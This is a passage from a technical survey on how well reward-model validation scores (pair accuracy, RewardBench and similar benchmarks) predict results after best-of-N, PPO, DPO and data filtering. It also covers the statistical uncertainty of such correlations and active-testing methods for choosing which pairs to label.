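Kim and colleagues warn against choosing a design only because it tracks $\gamma$ closely. With three correct and three incorrect solutions, the "beat all" rule had a higher $r^2$ with $\gamma$ than averaging did (0.94 against 0.89), but a lower $r^2$ with the results of PPO (0.74 against 0.83). Across the 16 designs, those that tracked $\gamma$ more closely generally predicted PPO results better, except that the very closest did slightly worse. Kim and colleagues compare this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

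A simpler explanation is that $\gamma$ comes entirely from best-of-N selection. In the published results for the 14 reward models, $\gamma$ and best-of-64 accuracy on the same problems have an $r^2$ of 0.99, so they are almost the same measurement. A design that tracks $\gamma$ more closely therefore predicts best-of-N results better, but we have no reason to expect it to be the best predictor of PPO results as well. PPO learns from all the responses it samples, not just the highest-scoring one, so it makes sense to give a reward model credit for a partly correct ordering. Kim and colleagues likewise say that PPO needs a stable learning signal more than a strictly correct ranking.

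Averaging has a slightly higher $r^2$ than the "beat all" rule in each comparison, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Only ten reward models have PPO results with the MetaMATH-Mistral policy, and the trained policies solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of the 500 problems. The standard error of one such score is about 2 points. Leaving out the one reward model that also served as gold raises the $r^2$ of the "beat all" rule from 0.74 to 0.79 and leaves averaging at 0.83. With the Llama policy, the published scores of nine reward models give an $r^2$ of 0.78 for "beat all" and 0.82 for averaging. The choice between the two rules matters far less than avoiding the RewardBench design, whose $r^2$ with PPO results was 0.00 for the MetaMATH-Mistral policy.

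Kim and colleagues also tested their three-against-three design with averaging on code and safety, using nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling. On code, it predicted the best-of-16 results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did. On safety, its $r^2$ was not significant, although its Spearman correlation was above 0.6. RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with the safety results. The safety results are much weaker evidence than the mathematics results because they came from 200 prompts and relied on GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each response was a refusal.

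### What the two studies can show about on-policy pairs

Only Wen and colleagues tested on-policy pairs directly. They found that these pairs didn't consistently help, but their ten reward models all had the same base model and training responses, so the same kinds of response are probably unfamiliar to all ten. If flipping more labels makes a reward model worse on everything, nearly any reasonable set of pairs will rank the ten in roughly the right order, and the source of the responses will hardly matter.

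Reward models trained on different data can behave differently. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback won by 13 points on UltraFeedback pairs and lost by 7 on on-policy pairs. Wen and colleagues removed this difference by training all their reward models on the same responses. Their result is good evidence that on-policy pairs aren't always necessary, but it can't show that they are unnecessary for choosing between reward models from different developers.

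Kim and colleagues used reward models from different developers, but none of their 16 mathematics designs used responses from either policy. They found that off-policy pairs can predict best-of-N results extremely well when the correct and incorrect solutions have similar formats and come from many models. On-policy pairs might have predicted those results equally well or better.

The single-source result is a mild warning for on-policy testing, since a policy is also a single source. But the four sources tested were all models other than the policy. The mistakes the reward model will have to recognise are the policy's own, so a lack of variety may do less harm in on-policy pairs. These pairs also avoid most of the format mismatch that ruined the RewardBench design, because both solutions come from the same model.

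Mixing responses from different models is safer in mathematics than elsewhere, because a wrong solution is wrong whichever model wrote it. In open-ended writing, mixing many sources also mixes levels of quality, so a reward model could score well just by recognising which responses came from stronger models.

### Later tests with other reward models

Of the later studies that tested parts of these findings, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* is the closest. It used 13 public reward models to train four small policies by reinforcement learning, with three runs for each combination. A separate reward model provided the gold reward. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward was below 0.4 for every policy and every version of accuracy, and sometimes negative. This is well below the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO, which suggests that the closely related reward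 models in Wen and colleagues' study made accuracy look more useful than it usually is.

The same experiments support matching the prompts to the intended use. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the results much less well than accuracy on examples from the policy's training set. Those examples came from UltraFeedback, so their prompts matched the intended use even though their responses were off-policy.

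The paper also tried giving more weight to pairs that the policy would be likely to write, and found no consistent benefit. The weighting was very mild because it used the average probability per token instead of the probability of the whole response. If the policy is 1,000 times as likely to write one 200-token response as another, the first gets only about 3.5% more weight. The weighted test was therefore still almost entirely off-policy, so it is not a second negative result for on-policy pairs.

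*R-Align* gives more evidence that the scoring rule can matter as much as the pairs. On HelpSteer3, a set of preference pairs, the model judges' accuracies were between 73% and 76% and correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the policies trained using those judges. A stricter score on the same pairs, which also took into account whether the judge's reasons were sound, correlated at 0.95. The narrow range of accuracies probably explains part of the difference, since small measurement errors can reorder models that are at most 3 points apart.

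*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares three sets of pairs that test whether a reward model can follow an individual user's preferences. Its own pairs best predicted the ranking of the resulting policies, but the Spearman correlations were only 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. The correlations for the other two sets were between 0.03 and 0.14. All the reported values are consistent with ranking only six reward models, and with six, even a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance.

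The strongest recent result in favour of pair accuracy comes from pairs that closely match the intended use. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) uses data that Frick and colleagues released, which includes an answer key and 32 responses from one model to each prompt. For each of five tests, it ranks 14 scorers, including a simple length baseline, by the regret of best-of-32 selection. The median Kendall correlation between this ranking and pair accuracy was 0.86, which means that accuracy put about 93% of the possible pairs of scorers in the right order. The correlation between scores and correctness predicted the ranking less well, at 0.64. The pairs came from the same responses that the scorers chose from, so the test was easier than predicting results on new prompts.

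## Studies that compare validation scores with results in use

The experiments in the previous section changed the pairs to find out which ones best predicted results in use. Other researchers take existing validation sets unchanged and check whether the reward models with higher scores give better results. How well the scores predict results varies a lot with how the models are used.

### Best-of-N with 113 reward models

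The largest test of this kind comes from *RewardBench 2*. Its builders took prompts from seven existing tests, which cover mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt from Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that had learned from example responses but not yet from preferences. Each of 113 reward models then picked one response to every prompt, and the builders graded the picks. A reward model's average grade had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. (Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.)

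Factuality was the part of the benchmark that correlated most strongly with the results, and the mathematics part predicted performance in mathematics and coding especially well. Focus and Ties were the weakest predictors. The builders attributed this to the seven tests not requiring the skills that these two parts measure.

The 113 reward models ranged from very bad to very good, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. The builders published individual scores for 17 reward models, including three they deliberately spoiled by training them on flipped labels. The benchmark score and the best-of-16 result correlate at 0.91 across all 17 models, but at only 0.65 without the three spoiled ones. A developer choosing among reward models that all work reasonably well should expect a correlation closer to 0.65.

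The choice of policy matters too. The builders also tried three stronger policies, but those got so many answers right that the 16 responses to a prompt differed too little in quality. Results on the seven tests no longer correlated even with each other, so the builders kept the weaker policy. This was a sensible way to get a clear signal, but it means the 0.87 was measured with a policy that had much room for improvement. With a strong policy on easy tasks, the benchmark would probably predict less well, and the choice of reward model would also matter less.

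### PPO: a plateau and a sharp drop

*RewardBench 2* also used the 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B SFT with PPO and measured each trained policy on nine tests. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on these tests.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu 3, trained on Tülu data or on Tülu and Skywork data | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
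| Built on Tülu 3, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu 3, trained on Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

(Tülu and Skywork are two public collections of preference pairs. The last two columns average different tests, so they are not comparable with each other.)

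The nine reward models in the first row differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them differ by only 1.2 points. Among these nine, benchmark score and PPO result correlate at −0.26, which is probably noise given so few models and such small differences. Across all 17 models the correlation is 0.72, but it falls to 0.21 without the worst reward model. A developer could therefore use the benchmark to detect a badly broken reward model, but not to rank the decent ones.

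Part of the plateau may come from how the builders measured success. For each reward model, they tried several training settings and reported the best intermediate version of the policy. A reward model that quickly improved the policy and then ruined it would be scored on the policy at its best, so this method hides some of the overoptimization that might otherwise distinguish the reward models.

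The three reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores and best-of-16 results, but they barely improved the policy. A developer who chose the reward model with the highest of the 17 scores would have ended up with the third-worst policy.

The likely reason is mismatched lineage. A reward model and a policy have matched lineage if both were initialized from the same model. The mismatch here was fairly mild, because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 are both versions of Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. Some of the 17 reward models had the same training data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, so we can compare them directly. Building the reward model on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of Tülu 3 lowered the PPO result by 3 to 6 points. Keeping Tülu 3 but switching from Tülu data to Skywork data lowered it by only 1 to 2 points.

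The builders attribute the smaller drop to the prompts, since PPO used prompts from the Tülu data. But the two datasets also have different responses. The Tülu data includes some generated by Tülu 3 8B SFT, so the reward models trained on it were trained partly on the policy's own responses. Either difference could explain the smaller drop.

The builders call the matched reward models "on-policy" and the mismatched ones "off-policy", but these labels do not refer to the validation pairs. The study did not test whether on-policy pairs would have predicted the failures.

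Pairs collected from the developer's own policy before training might not have exposed the problem. The best-of-16 test used responses from Tülu 3 8B SFT, the same policy that PPO started from, and the three Llama-based reward models did best on it, so they were evidently good at judging that policy's responses, at least on those tests. The problem may have appeared only after the policy changed, or it may have come from low reward variance, which pair accuracy doesn't measure. In the first case, pairs from a partly trained policy might have exposed it.

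Other benchmarks would not have predicted the mismatched reward models' poor results in PPO. All five scored between 87.1 and 89.3 on the original RewardBench, higher than any of the matched ones, and scores on RM-Bench and Preference Proxy Evaluations showed the same general pattern. RewardBench 2 recommends that developers who plan to use PPO apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model and prompts, rather than download the reward model itself.

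### Human votes on the trained policies

Most of these studies use a program or another model to judge which policy is better, but Frick and colleagues asked people. They used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, and collected 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

They trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy to make the chosen response in each comparison pair more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO needs no reward scores during training. The starting policy wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored them, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen response. The rejected response came from a randomly drawn position in the reward model's ranking, and this position was the same for every reward model. The nine training runs therefore differed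 only in how the reward models had ranked the same responses.

The votes gave each policy an Arena score, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred. The trained policies scored between 1172 and 1216, so voters would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. The starting policy scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models brought no improvement, although all nine had done well on RewardBench.

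In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a web page about the same study, Frick, Li and colleagues list each reward model's validation scores next to the Arena scores. The table combines the correlations they report with others calculated from those lists.

| Validation score | Correlation with Arena score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs labelled by Arena users | 0.77 |
| The same, judged by each reward model's weaker categories | 0.80 |
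| Accuracy on Arena users' hard prompts only | 0.71 |
| Accuracy on right and wrong mathematics answers | 0.75 |
| Accuracy on right and wrong answers, average of five tests | 0.60 |
| Agreement with people on the ranking of 20 language models (hard prompts) | −0.05 |
| RewardBench score | negative |

The sixth row compares two rankings of the 20 language models that wrote the Arena responses. One ranks them by the share of comparisons they win according to people, and the other by the share they win according to the reward model. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B almost reproduced the human ranking on hard prompts, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95. But it ranked only 56.6% of the individual pairs correctly, the lowest figure of the nine, and its policy was among the worst. A reward model can rank language models accurately by average strength and still be poor at choosing between two particular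 responses. Only the ability to choose between particular responses helps during training, because all the responses come from one policy.

For the result in the second row, Frick and colleagues put the scores for categories such as coding, mathematics and easy prompts on a common scale, then summarised each reward model by a low point in its range instead of its average. This raised the correlation for nearly every measure. They suggest this is because a policy can exploit any category that its reward model scores badly. That explanation is plausible, but with so few policies, the difference between 0.77 and 0.80 is far too small to support it.

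Accuracy on Arena pairs had an advantage. The voters and the validation labels came from the same website, and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts came from the same pool as the validation prompts. Only the responses came from elsewhere, since none of the 20 models that wrote them was the one being trained. This is more evidence that off-policy pairs can predict well when the prompts and judges match the intended use, and it agrees with what Wen and colleagues found when they changed the source of the responses.

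The negative correlation for RewardBench is weaker evidence against the benchmark than it appears. Frick and colleagues chose the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, so those scores vary too little to give a reliable correlation.

The effect of lineage is also less clear in this experiment. InternLM2-7B-Reward raised the policy's Arena score by 26 points despite coming from a different model family, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which comes from the same family as the policy, did not raise it at all. DPO may be less sensitive than PPO to a mismatch in lineage here, because the reward model only scores responses from the starting policy.

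### Fixed pairs and a policy that keeps changing

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tests whether accuracy on fixed pairs predicts results when the policy keeps changing. It uses short stories, where no program can check which of two responses is better.

The study trained a judge with 32 billion parameters on pairs of human-written stories from Reddit, labelled by which story had received more votes. This judge served as the gold standard and agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then relabelled other pairs of Reddit stories, and the study trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate it. All the models came from the Qwen3 family.

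The smaller judges came in two types. Answer-Only judges gave a verdict immediately and learned by copying the gold judge's verdicts. Thinking judges wrote out their reasoning first and were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the right verdict. On 1,000 validation pairs of human-written stories, the Thinking judges were more accurate at every size.

Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train policies with online DPO. At each step, the current policy wrote two new stories for each prompt and learned from the judge's choice between them, so every pair was on-policy. The gold judge rated the policies every 10 steps for about 460 steps, using Elo ratings on the same scale as the Arena scores.

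The Answer-Only judge trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. On average, its policy's peak rating was 126 points higher, so the gold judge would prefer its stories about 67% of the time. The gaps ranged from −35 to 302 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in five of the eight. Policies trained by Thinking judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained by Answer-Only judges.

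Among judges of the same type, too, the more accurate judge did not always train the better policy. The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge at several stages of its training. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the final version, which had 82.3%. In another comparison, which judge produced the better policy depended on when policy training stopped. The trained Thinking judge took its policy to a peak of 803 points, but by step 460 the policy had fallen to 501, while an untrained judge with only about 60% accuracy had brought its policy to 542.

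These results do not show that reasoning makes a judge worse for training, because the two types of judge also learned in different ways. The gold judge is an Answer-Only model from the same family, so it and the Answer-Only judges may share preferences unrelated to good writing. When a different Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred the Answer-Only story in 42, close to the 40 expected by chance. The policies had also become repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best Answer-Only policy began with the same line.

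The study did not measure how well each type of judge agreed with the gold judge on pairs of the policies' own stories from early and late in training, although the gold judge could have labelled such pairs. This measurement would matter most for choosing validation pairs. If the Thinking judges had lost their lead on late pairs, that would be good evidence for validating with fresh on-policy pairs. Raychev and colleagues tried to work out this agreement afterwards, but their records did not identify individual prompts and responses reliably enough.

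### Filtering a dataset requires comparisons between prompts

Best-of-N and DPO both compare responses to the same prompt. Some developers instead use a reward model to score a large collection of prompts and responses, and keep, say, the top 30% as training data. This ranks responses to different prompts against each other, which ordinary comparison pairs don't test because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

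Suppose a dataset contains two prompts with two responses each. For the first prompt, the responses deserve grades of 9 and 4, and the reward model scores them 1.2 and −0.3. For the second, they deserve 3 and 2 and get −0.4 and −0.8. A filter that keeps the two highest-scoring responses of the four gives an average grade of 6.5. Now suppose the reward model adds 2.5 to both scores for the second prompt because of its topic, making them 2.1 and 1.7. The filter would then keep those two responses, with an average grade of 2.5. Pair accuracy is 100% in both cases because the better response to each prompt still gets the higher score.

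Because both responses in a pair share such an offset, comparison pairs can't reveal it, however many are used, and Bradley–Terry training doesn't correct it.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measure the effect directly. Their test lets a reward model select a fixed share of a pool of rated responses and reports the average rating of the selected set. For one experiment they trained small reward models on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated four responses to each prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Let $e_j$ be the reward model's error on response $j$, meaning its score minus the human rating. The average squared error over the $n$ responses to a prompt splits into two parts:

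$$\frac1n\sum_j e_j^2=\frac1n\sum_j(e_j-\bar e)^2+\bar e^{\,2}$$

The first part measures errors in the differences between responses. The second measures whether the scores for the whole prompt are too high or too low on average, and only this part changes with an offset. One version of the reward model trained on both parts. Another also used both, but with a different prompt's average rating in place of the correct one, and a third left out the second part. Everything else was the same, and each version had five training runs. The table shows the results for the larger, 1.7-billion-parameter models on 1,123 new prompts.

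| Training target | Pair accuracy | Average rating of the selected 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct average for each prompt | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| Average from another prompt | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| No average | 76.1% | 3.226 |

The version with the highest pair accuracy selected the worst set. Random selection would give an average rating of 2.850 and perfect selection 3.808. The first version achieved 52% of that possible gain, and the third achieved 39%. The first version selected a better set than the third in all five pairs of runs, and the same reversal occurred with the smaller models.

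A difference of 0.8 percentage points in accuracy is small, and higher accuracy doesn't generally make selection worse. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained on pairs from a related dataset instead, the version with correct averages was best on both measures. Standard Bradley–Terry training did poorly in that experiment. Its pair accuracy was 66.8%, compared with 65.0% for the version without averages, but the set it selected was rated 0.12 points lower.

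In another experiment, they changed the reward models' scores without changing pair accuracy. For each prompt, they subtracted the model's average score on 12 separately generated responses from each score. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the selected set fell for all six public reward models they tested, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. In the worst case, it fell from 3.27 to 2.94. Random selection would give 2.83, so that model lost about three quarters of its advantage over random selection.

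A second limitation of pair tests for filtering is that they usually leave out ties, so a prompt whose responses are all equal in quality contributes nothing. But a filter should keep all of those responses if they are excellent and none if they are poor. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's data, choosing a reward model by the quality of the responses it selected on some prompts, rather than by pair accuracy, improved selection on the other prompts by 0.04 points. That small benefit disappeared when they removed the prompts whose four responses all had the same rating.

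It is not yet clear how much this matters for a policy trained on the selected data. In a preliminary test, the researchers fine-tuned policies on data selected with and without the subtraction and found no difference. But neither kind of policy clearly beat the model it started from, so the test may not have been sensitive enough. A developer who filters across prompts can validate with individually rated responses to many prompts, since pairs of responses to the same prompt don't test comparisons across prompts. The problem doesn't arise when a developer keeps the best few responses to each prompt.

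### How far to trust a correlation over a few reward models

A validation set may contain thousands of pairs, but a study of results in use gets only one data point from each reward model. If the reward models were a random sample, a rough 95% interval for a correlation $r$ over $n$ of them would be

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh} r\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

| Study and use | Reward models | Correlation | Rough 95% interval |
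|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Frick and colleagues, human votes after DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| RewardBench 2, PPO with the nine good matched models | 9 | −0.26 | −0.79 to 0.49 |
| Personalized RewardBench, PPO | 6 | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

Only the first interval is narrow enough to be of much use, and even that one understates the uncertainty. Reward models that share a base model or training data tend to succeed and fail together, so 113 of them provide less information than 113 unrelated ones. If they provided only as much information as 20 unrelated models, the interval would run from about 0.70 to 0.95.

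In the voting study, the correlation between accuracy and votes depends heavily on one family of reward models. The two best policies came from Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B, which were also the two most accurate reward models on hard Arena prompts. Accuracy on those prompts correlates with the votes at 0.71 across all nine reward models, but at only 0.28 without the two Athene models. Frick and colleagues also compared many combinations of measures and prompt categories on the same nine policies. These correlations are noisy, so the highest of them is likely to be an overestimate.

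*Personalized RewardBench*, which covers individual users' preferences, is an even clearer case. Its six reward models come from only two families. The policy was a small Qwen2.5 model, and a larger Qwen2.5 model graded its responses from 0 to 1 according to each user's criteria. Without a reward model, the policy averaged 0.136.

| Reward model | Pair accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
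| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

InternLM2 1.8B, the least accurate reward model, came second in both uses. Without it, the Spearman correlation rises from 0.26 to 0.70 for best-of-N and from 0.37 to 0.90 for PPO, so a researcher who had not tested it would have reported that the benchmark predicts PPO results very well. The correlation of 0.37 could also have arisen by chance, since six reward models in random order would produce one at least that high about a quarter of the time.

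The paper supports its rankings with confidence intervals of about three percentage points either way for each accuracy. These intervals show how much the accuracies might change with different pairs, but not how much the results might change with different reward models, which is the larger uncertainty. Even the order of the accuracies is uncertain, since four of the six lie within 3 points of each other. Elsewhere the paper reports different accuracies for the same six models, with Skywork-V2 8B at 62.0% instead of 68.5%.

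The PPO runs were unstable. Two of the six policies scored lower on average than the starting policy. The policy trained with Skywork-V2 8B scored 0.36 on questions about lifestyle but 0.02 on questions about society. The researchers had switched off the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which may have made such collapses more likely. They did only one run per reward model, so a second run could change the ranking. Two of the six reward models more than doubled the policy's score even though none shared its lineage, so PPO can work despite mismatched lineage.

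To fix these problems, a study needs more reward models from different developers, not more pairs, and preferably several training runs with each reward model. If that costs too much, the researchers can at least recompute the correlation with each reward model left out in turn, then each family, and report how much it changes.

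## Selecting test pairs actively

A reward model can score a million unlabelled pairs cheaply, but human judgements are slow and expensive, and many add little information. If the model is nearly certain to rank a pair correctly, labelling that pair will hardly change our estimate of the model's accuracy. Developers can therefore use fewer labels by choosing which pairs to send to the judges. But the chosen pairs are not a random sample, so the model's accuracy on them can differ greatly from its accuracy in use.

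### Why pairs chosen for training make a skewed test

A developer might select pairs to train a reward model or to test one, and the best pairs for each purpose are different. For training, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, look for the pairs whose labels would reveal most about the reward model's weights. They treat the last layer of the reward model as a formula that multiplies each response's features $\phi$ by a set of weights and adds up the results. The Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine a model's weights, is then

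$$\mathcal I=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,(\phi_{i1}-\phi_{i2})(\phi_{i1}-\phi_{i2})^{\top}$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability that a judge will prefer the first response in pair $i$. (Psychometricians use the same measure to choose exam questions.)

The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 when the reward model gives both responses an equal chance of winning, but only about 0.02 when their scores differ by 4. The other factor grows as the responses' features become more different, which usually widens the score gap too. The most informative pairs therefore have moderate score gaps. With a single feature, the information is greatest at a gap of about 2.4, where the model gives one response a 92% chance of winning. The method selects the batch with the largest determinant of $\mathcal I$, which also favours batches whose pairs differ from each other in their features.

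Shen and colleagues tested this method on two datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness, using an existing reward model to supply the labels. In each round, the method chose 125 to 1,000 pairs from about 20,000 candidates. Both the method and a variant that also takes earlier rounds into account needed fewer labels and learned more steadily than six alternatives. The researchers measured this on prompts separate from the selected pairs, with 500 responses each.

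The selected pairs would have been a misleading test. One of the alternatives labels the pairs that the current reward model is least certain about. A well-calibrated reward model ranks only about half of these correctly, whether its accuracy on all pairs is 65% or 95%. Another model that wasn't used to select the pairs could easily do better on them, even if it is worse overall. Choosing pairs by Fisher information causes a milder version of this problem, because it over-represents unusual responses and leaves out many pairs that are easy for the current model.

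Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Active Testing* that training and testing also treat noise differently. If sensible judges split evenly on a pair, a reward model learns very little from its label, so a good training method may avoid it. But if such pairs are common in use, an accuracy estimate has to include them. In an experiment with images, a popular rule for selecting training data, which avoids this kind of noise, gave less precise test results than a simple rule based on the model's total uncertainty.

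### Active testing and its weights

Kossen and colleagues select some test items with higher probability than others, then correct for the difference. To apply their method to comparison pairs, a tester starts with a pool of $N$ unlabelled pairs and a budget for $M$ labels. The reward model ranks the two responses in each pair, and a second model, the surrogate, estimates the probability that each ranking is wrong. The tester then draws a pair at random, giving more weight to pairs whose rankings are more likely to be wrong, and asks a judge to label it. After each label, the tester can retrain the surrogate before drawing from the remaining pairs.

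Let $\ell_m$ be 1 if the reward model ranked the $m$-th drawn pair wrongly and 0 if it ranked it correctly, and let $q_m$ be the probability with which the tester drew that pair at that step. If every remaining pair had the same chance, this probability would be $u_m=1/(N-m+1)$. The estimated error rate is

$$\hat R=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m\,\ell_m,\qquad v_m=1+\Big(\frac{u_m}{q_m}-1\Big)\,\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

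and the estimated accuracy is $1-\hat R$. With equal chances, $q_m=u_m$ and every weight is 1. Suppose the pool has 1,000 pairs and the budget is 100 labels. If the first pair drawn had twice the average chance of selection, its weight is 0.55, and if it had half the average chance, its weight is 1.90.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated draws, if every remaining pair has a known, non-zero chance of selection at every step. Always taking the pairs with the highest expected loss breaks this condition. Kossen and colleagues set a minimum probability for every item, which also prevents very large weights. An inaccurate surrogate makes the estimate noisier but not biased. The weights only recover the accuracy on the pool, so the pool has to resemble the pairs encountered in use. They also can't correct wrong labels.

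The weights depend on how the tester drew each pair, not on which reward model ranked it. The same labelled pairs can therefore give unbiased estimates for any number of reward models, though the reduction in labels needed may be smaller for models the surrogate did not account for.

### Restoring the proportions of the pool

Models A and B from the earlier calculations show why the weights matter. A is better on close pairs, by 67% to 60%, and B is better on wide pairs, by 98% to 95%. Suppose 90% of the pool is wide and 10% is close, but the tester draws half the sample from each group. Wide pairs need a weight of $0.9/0.5=1.8$ and close pairs need $0.1/0.5=0.2$.

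| How the accuracy is calculated | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs in the pool | 92% | 94% |
| Half wide and half close, no weights | 81% | 79% |
| Half wide and half close, weights of 1.8 and 0.2 | 92% | 94% |

Without the weights, the tester would choose the wrong model for this pool, and more labels would only make the tester more confident in that choice.

Removing the bias does not guarantee that you will need fewer labels. To estimate B's accuracy with a given precision, the weighted half-and-half sample needs about 28% fewer labels than a random sample. But to detect B's lead over A at two standard errors, it needs about 1,650 labels (if the models make their mistakes independently), while a random sample needs about 1,500. Most of the uncertainty about the lead comes from the wide pairs, and the half-and-half sample contains too few of them.

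Selection can also favour likely errors too strongly. Kossen and colleagues derive a selection probability proportional to the expected loss, which for pair accuracy is the probability of a wrong ranking. B misranks 40% of close pairs and 2% of wide ones, so this rule would put 66% of the labels on close pairs. Errors on wide pairs would then be rare in the sample, but each would count about 18 times as much as an error on a close pair, so the estimate would be no more precise than one from a random sample. Selecting in proportion to the square root of the error probability would put 32% of the labels on close pairs and need about 37% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision.

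### How many labels active testing has saved

In experiments with image classifiers, Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the simpler datasets and about half as many on a harder one. They found similar savings when estimating accuracy. However, they compared median errors over many runs, which give little weight to occasional runs with large errors.

The choice of surrogate made a large difference. When one image classifier was its own surrogate, active testing did worse than random sampling, because a model's own predictions don't reveal its confident mistakes. The best surrogate in that experiment was a random forest, a very different kind of model that needs less compute. For a reward model that overrates long responses, the surrogate should not share that bias.

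Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the method's computation enough for language models by using a small surrogate and never retraining it. On text classification tasks, this typically cut the estimation error by 25% to 50%. They also estimate the error from a single run by resampling the weighted losses. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time, so they can usefully warn a tester when the method is working badly, but they are slightly optimistic.

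In one experiment, active testing did poorly on a set of film-review sentences when Llama 2 70B was both the surrogate and the model under test. Of the 45 items with the highest loss, 75% had the wrong label, and removing the 136 worst items solved the problem. A likely explanation is that a confident surrogate gives a mislabeled item very little chance of selection, so when one is selected, the model's apparent mistake gets a huge weight. The same problem could easily occur with reward models, because the labels of close comparison pairs are often doubtful.

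Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that two versions of this weighting failed to beat random sampling when language models had to write out their answers. They attribute this to large weights on items where the surrogate was confident but the tested model was not. Their alternative divides the pool into five groups by how much the surrogate's answers vary, samples at random within each group, and weights each group's result by its share of the pool, as in the example with weights of 1.8 and 0.2. This saved 22.9% of the labels on average. Apart from rounding, their settings never sample one group more than about 1.7 times as densely as another, which gives up some of the possible saving to protect against a bad surrogate.

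All these experiments used classifiers or models answering questions with known answers. The mathematics also applies to reward models, but the size of the saving may differ.

### Labelling only the disagreements

A tester who only wants to know which of two reward models is more accurate can use a simpler method. As in the bread example, only the pairs on which the models disagree affect the comparison. The tester can therefore have both models rank the whole pool and label a random sample of the pairs on which they disagree. Multiplying the difference in accuracy on that sample by the share of the pool on which the models disagree gives an estimate of the difference across the whole pool.

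If models A and B make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 11% of the pool, and B is right in 58% of the disagreements. B's lead is therefore $0.11\times(0.58-0.42)$, or about 1.7 percentage points. About 160 labelled disagreements are enough to put this lead two standard errors above zero, compared with about 1,500 random pairs. Labelling only the disagreements requires no surrogate or guess about which pairs are difficult, but it does not measure either model's accuracy, because the pairs on which they agree have no labels.

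### The largest disagreements

In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) also label disagreements, but they take the largest ones instead of a random sample. They collected prompts from six tests of language models and had a model rewrite them to reduce the chance that the reward models had already seen them. For each of 1,000 prompts, they generated five responses with models drawn from a pool of 20. Ten reward models scored every response. The researchers rescaled each reward model's scores so that its lowest score across the dataset became 0 and its highest became 1.

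For reward models $i$ and $j$ with rescaled scores $s_i$ and $s_j$, the discrepancy on a pair of responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ is

$$\Big|\big[s_i(y_1)-s_i(y_2)\big]-\big[s_j(y_1)-s_j(y_2)\big]\Big|$$

Luo and colleagues compared ten reward models two at a time, which made 45 matches. For each match, they selected the ten response pairs with the largest discrepancy, 450 in total, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged which response in each pair was better. A reward model scored a win if it agreed with the judge and its opponent did not. They then used a Bradley–Terry model to rank the reward models from these wins.

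| Rank | Reward model | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 91.6% |
| 2 | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 74.8% |
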